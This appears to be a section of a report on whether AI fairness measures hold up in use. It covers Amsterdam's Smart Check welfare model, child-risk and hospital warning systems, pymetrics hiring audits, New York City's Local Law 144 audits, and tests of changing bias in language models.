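Outsiders can take part in the committee behind prEN 18283. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses were represented among the roughly 200 participants at its November 2025 meeting. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the unions proposed more guidance on reducing bias when a working draft of prEN 18283 circulated in March.

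But the public can't read the committee's agendas or minutes, and a non-governmental organisation complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. The Ombudsman nevertheless asked the Commission to be more open, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

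One argument for leaving the choice to providers is that no single measure suits every system. Davis and Schmidt warn that a standard can be too prescriptive for such varied uses as well as too vague to help. Providers also know their own data best, and a written choice gives the authorities something to challenge. Outside audits cost money, and some critics think the law already requires too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and this year's amendments "more cosmetic than real".

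These arguments are stronger for the choice of measure than for the tolerance. A provider may well know best which mistakes its system tends to make, but it has no special insight into how many good borrowers in group B should go without a loan. A generous tolerance also saves it money. Sector regulators could set a maximum gap for lending or hiring and leave providers to justify anything stricter or more specific.

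Keeping the chosen measure, tolerance and result secret is also hard to defend. A provider may have good reasons to hide how its model works, but publishing these would reveal little about that. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, includes a "fairness position statement", where a team explains its choice of criteria in plain language. If the lender published one, a refused applicant could read that it tolerates a gap of 10 points among good borrowers, and object that this leaves up to 30 more people in every 1,000 without a loan.

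## Does fairness built in at the design stage last in use?

A lender's own fairness test before launch shows how its system treated one set of applicants at one time. After launch, different people apply, staff decide how far to trust the scores, and the provider may change the model. Amsterdam measured bias in a welfare-screening model called Smart Check before and after putting it into use, and got very different results.

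### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The applicant may have to wait for the money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

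Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019. That year, the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam wanted a model that would flag fewer people than its caseworkers did, find errors in a larger share of the applications it flagged, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

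The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications were "investigation-worthy". It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how it reaches a score. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to the city's public description, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

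Amsterdam chose the false positive share as its test of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that officials wanted groups to bear the harm of needless investigations equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

### The first model and its repair

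The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Privacy law kept the reporters from seeing individual records, so city officials ran the reporters' tests on the real data, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The first model's results by nationality were as follows.

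| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: flagged ÷ everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged ÷ all not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

These figures also imply each group's base rate, here the share of its applications that were worth investigating:

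base rate = 1 − (false positive share ÷ false positive rate)

This gives about 47% for Dutch applicants (1 − 13.7/25.9) and about 60% for non-Dutch applicants (1 − 17.7/43.9).

The model's flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The gap looked smaller on the city's chosen measure, partly because the non-Dutch group contained fewer people who could be wrongly flagged. The model also missed about 56% of the Dutch applications worth investigating and 41% of the non-Dutch ones.

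All of these figures depend on the investigators' judgement. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, and if investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the true base rate for that group was below 60%.

The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found the opposite bias. They more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

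The team knew the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it reweighted the training data. It gave investigation-worthy cases more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not. Afterwards, the false positive shares of the Western and non-Western groups were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The repair also widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

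### The pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The register now lists Smart Check as "out of use", but the city still said in its last edit to the entry, in September 2025, that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process.

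### What people in Amsterdam concluded

The city's Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check since city staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. Staff used fewer variables and dropped age in response to its feedback, but in March 2022 the council still asked them to stop the experiment. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

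Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have approved the system, because its members were afraid of another scandal. That may be true, but the members objected to the system's purpose, and no change to the variables could have resolved that. Any process for asking people what they value has to allow for them not wanting the system at all.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also thought the idea was fundamentally bad. He warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off. He would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

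Others thought the city gave up too early. De Koning and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, says she and her colleagues learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start. She thinks all the protocols hid questions that politicians should have answered, such as when profiling is justified.

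Berkers's argument would be stronger with a direct comparison of the model's bias and the caseworkers' bias. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

### When different people apply

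One of the pilot's problems was predictable. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants were worth investigating, and the first model's error rates stayed the same. It would flag 31 of those 70 and 241 of the 930 who had done nothing wrong. About 89% of its flags would be wrong, up from 40%. A test before launch on a realistic mix of applications would have revealed this, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed it.

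The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Suppose reweighting had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, with base rates still at 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. The false positive rates would then be 28% and 38%. If only 7% of each group were worth investigating in live use, the false positive shares would become 26% and 35%, and non-Dutch applicants would again be worse off. In the pilot, however, Dutch applicants were worse off, so a fall in base rates can't be the whole explanation.

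Chance may have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 26 more women were wrongly flagged. That gives a *z* of about 1.8, just below the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The city had good reason to stop, because it could no longer say that the model was fair, but the pilot was too small to show that the new bias would last.

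Medical imaging provides broader evidence that a model can become less fair when it is used on new people. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues studied models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. The models used clues about patients' demographic groups as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Correcting for this could close the fairness gaps on data similar to the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often no longer the fairest on data from elsewhere.

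Commercial face and speech recognition has had similar trouble. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes three academic audits in India, which all found that services with good results on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces or voices.

Before launch, a developer can test a model on data from several hospitals, cities or years. This will expose a model that works in only one place, but it can't show how the model will perform for people unlike anyone in the data. Amsterdam found its reversal only because it measured again with live applications.

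### When the target was wrong from the start

Sometimes a system is unfair in use because it was designed to predict the wrong thing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work for the auditing organisation Eticas, report on a Latin American government's model that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families.

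The developers tried five targets and picked the one the model could predict best. But many abused children never enter such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides against it or nobody reports the case. The model therefore directed caseworkers to children who resembled the agency's past cases. Children from indigenous communities got higher scores than others, although the developers had left indigenous status out of the data.

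The model's headline performance score was 0.94, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen child who is later separated above a randomly chosen child who is not. At the agency's threshold, which flagged the top 5% of scores, the model caught only 73% of the children who were later separated. About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated, so among 100,000 children the model would flag 5,000 and catch 219 of the 300 who were later separated. About 96% of its flags would be for children who were not later separated. A caseworker who heard only that the model was "94% accurate" would trust it too much.

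A test at the design stage could have found nearly all of this. The developers knew the five targets and could have compared each with what the agency wanted to prevent. They could also have noticed that the agency would score 16- and 17-year-olds every month, though the training data contained nobody of that age.

Eticas delivered its audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms. Both are auditors who want funders to pay for more audits, so they have a stake in the count, and much of their evidence is their own work. But unless their count is far too low, most of these algorithms have not had an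 independent check.

### When staff decide what a score means

The effect of a score depends on the people who use it. Eticas audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating, using 2,874 records from one hospital. Each hospital's doctors negotiate the vital-sign levels that trigger an alert, so two hospitals with the same software may treat the same patient differently.

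The developers deliberately made Robot Laura overcautious. It predicted deaths at roughly twice the real rate, so it missed fewer dying patients. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were right 68% of the time for men but only 39% of the time for women. It also missed more of the women who were in danger than its auditors considered acceptable. If nurses learned that most warnings about young women were false, they might start to ignore those warnings, and the women would be worse off even though the software had not changed.

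A test of the model before launch can show the difference in accuracy, but not how nurses respond to it. To learn that, a hospital has to watch what staff do with the warnings or run a randomised trial like the one in Dane County's court. Smart Check's team sensibly trained staff not to rely too much on the model, but the training doesn't establish that staff use its scores carefully.

### Fair on average, unfair for particular jobs

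The largest study of a hiring system in use concerns pymetrics, a vendor that had job applicants play online games measuring traits such as attention to risk and willingness to trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics's database. Employers usually rejected applicants the model didn't recommend. The company aimed to remove bias from every model before a client used it. Outside researchers it funded inspected seven models and found that they had constraints against adverse impact.

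*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Overall, the hiring models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That gives an impact ratio of 0.90, above the four-fifths mark of 0.8, and the ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were also above that mark.

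The researchers then looked at each job separately, since US guidelines apply to employers job by job. They counted a job as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
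| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

The percentages in the second row are corrected for the number of tests, since some positions would fail by chance. Without that correction, 17.6% of the positions had adverse impact on black applicants. The 25.9% is a share of applications, not of positions or people. It is much higher than the 10.6% because some of the failing positions attracted many black applicants.

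An average can hide such gaps. Suppose the invented lender has two branches, each with 500 applicants from each group. One approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the other does the reverse. Each branch has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the lender overall approves 50% of each group and has a ratio of 1. In the pymetrics data, the gaps mostly did not cancel out like this, because only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Instead, the average looked acceptable because most jobs had smaller gaps than the worst ones.

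The study is limited because applicants had reported their race in only 40% of cases and the researchers could not tell who would have done the job well. Adverse impact also doesn't make a model unlawful by itself. Bommasani and colleagues don't establish why the gaps appeared after the company had tried to remove them. One possible reason is that applicants for a particular job played the games differently from the people pymetrics had tested its model on. Before launch, pymetrics could have checked each model against people likely to apply for that job, but only real applications could confirm the result.

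They also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation at all, more than chance would produce if the models were unrelated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are less worried about many employers sharing an algorithm. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one either way, and that discrimination may be easier to detect in one algorithm than in many. That may be little comfort to someone rejected ten times, and detecting the discrimination still requires access to the vendor's data.

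### New York City's yearly audit

New York City requires repeated checks on hiring software. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary with impact ratios by sex and race, and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

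*Null Compliance* (2024), an early study, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers largely decide whether theirs do. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that lawyers may advise a company with a bad result not to publish it, since the audit could help somebody sue. Published results may therefore be better than typical ones.

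Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Several of the problems they found would make it hard for anyone to tell whether fairness had lasted:

- The law allows auditors to pool data from many employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Pooling can hide the same gaps as pymetrics's overall average.
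- Some auditors used invented test data. One generated applicants' scores at random, which reveals nothing about the tool.
- Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. If the missing people were spread across groups like everyone else, 28% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. If they all belonged to the group in question, 70% could be.
- Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13. Some employers had posted the new audit over the old one, so that nobody could compare them.

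New York City has not checked compliance with its AI hiring law very carefully either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department.

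The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has gained money and staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department's overall enforcement to become more aggressive. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but pooled data would still hide what happens in any one job.

### When the provider changes the model

Even a careful yearly audit can be out of date before the next one if the employer rents its model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models from five providers whether to invest in an invented start-up, and how much. Facchini kept the pitch the same but varied the founder's name and university, and ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in total.

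Of the four models in the first round, providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. In 2025 it had offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others, and a year later about €13,000 more. Taken together, its nine measured preferences had changed by more than chance would explain. No single change was large enough to pass the strictest statistical test, so the evidence better supports a change in the overall pattern than a reduction in any one bias.

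Newer models were still biased toward elite founders, but in different ways. In 2025, DeepSeek's model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had fallen by about two-thirds.

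A preference for elite universities is not illegal and may make commercial sense, as Facchini acknowledges. The experiment is about how long a measurement stays accurate. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, while an audit in New York is valid for up to a year. No test at the design stage could have caught a change the provider had not yet made. Facchini recommends recording which version of the model produced each answer and repeating the audit whenever the model changes.

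The elite preference itself appeared in all 16 test runs. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues offer a possible reason in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026). They examined over 780 saved stages of language models in training and found that social biases emerge very early and then stay broadly stable. An employer can therefore expect a new model to have biases, but can't assume they will be the same size as the old one's. Changing vendors adds uncertainty, since *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports wide differences among ten models from nine vendors.

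### Where fairness has lasted

In the same studies, however, almost nine in ten of the pymetrics positions tested for black applicants had no detectable adverse impact, and for Hispanic applicants the figure was 99%. The data came from real applications over four years. Some positions had as few as 30 applicants of known race, which is too few to rule out a large gap, and nobody knows how the models would have done without the company's corrections. Still, the results don't support the view that fairness always disappears once a system is in use.

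Rodolfa and colleagues' work on scarce public services is also encouraging, because their separate cutoffs still reduced the gaps between groups on later data. But this was a simulation with historical records, and the agencies served much the same communities in both periods. Over a shorter period, Facchini tested six models in both September and October 2026. Three showed no reliable change, one changed clearly, one may have changed, and Google had replaced the sixth with a new version.

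Yang and colleagues found that the medical imaging models that stayed fairest in new settings were often those that encoded the least information about patients' demographic groups, rather than those with the smallest gaps between groups in the original data. Developers can measure this before launch, and a hospital choosing between two models that both pass its fairness test could prefer the one whose internal representations make a patient's race or sex harder to predict. The hospital would still need to measure the results on its own patients.
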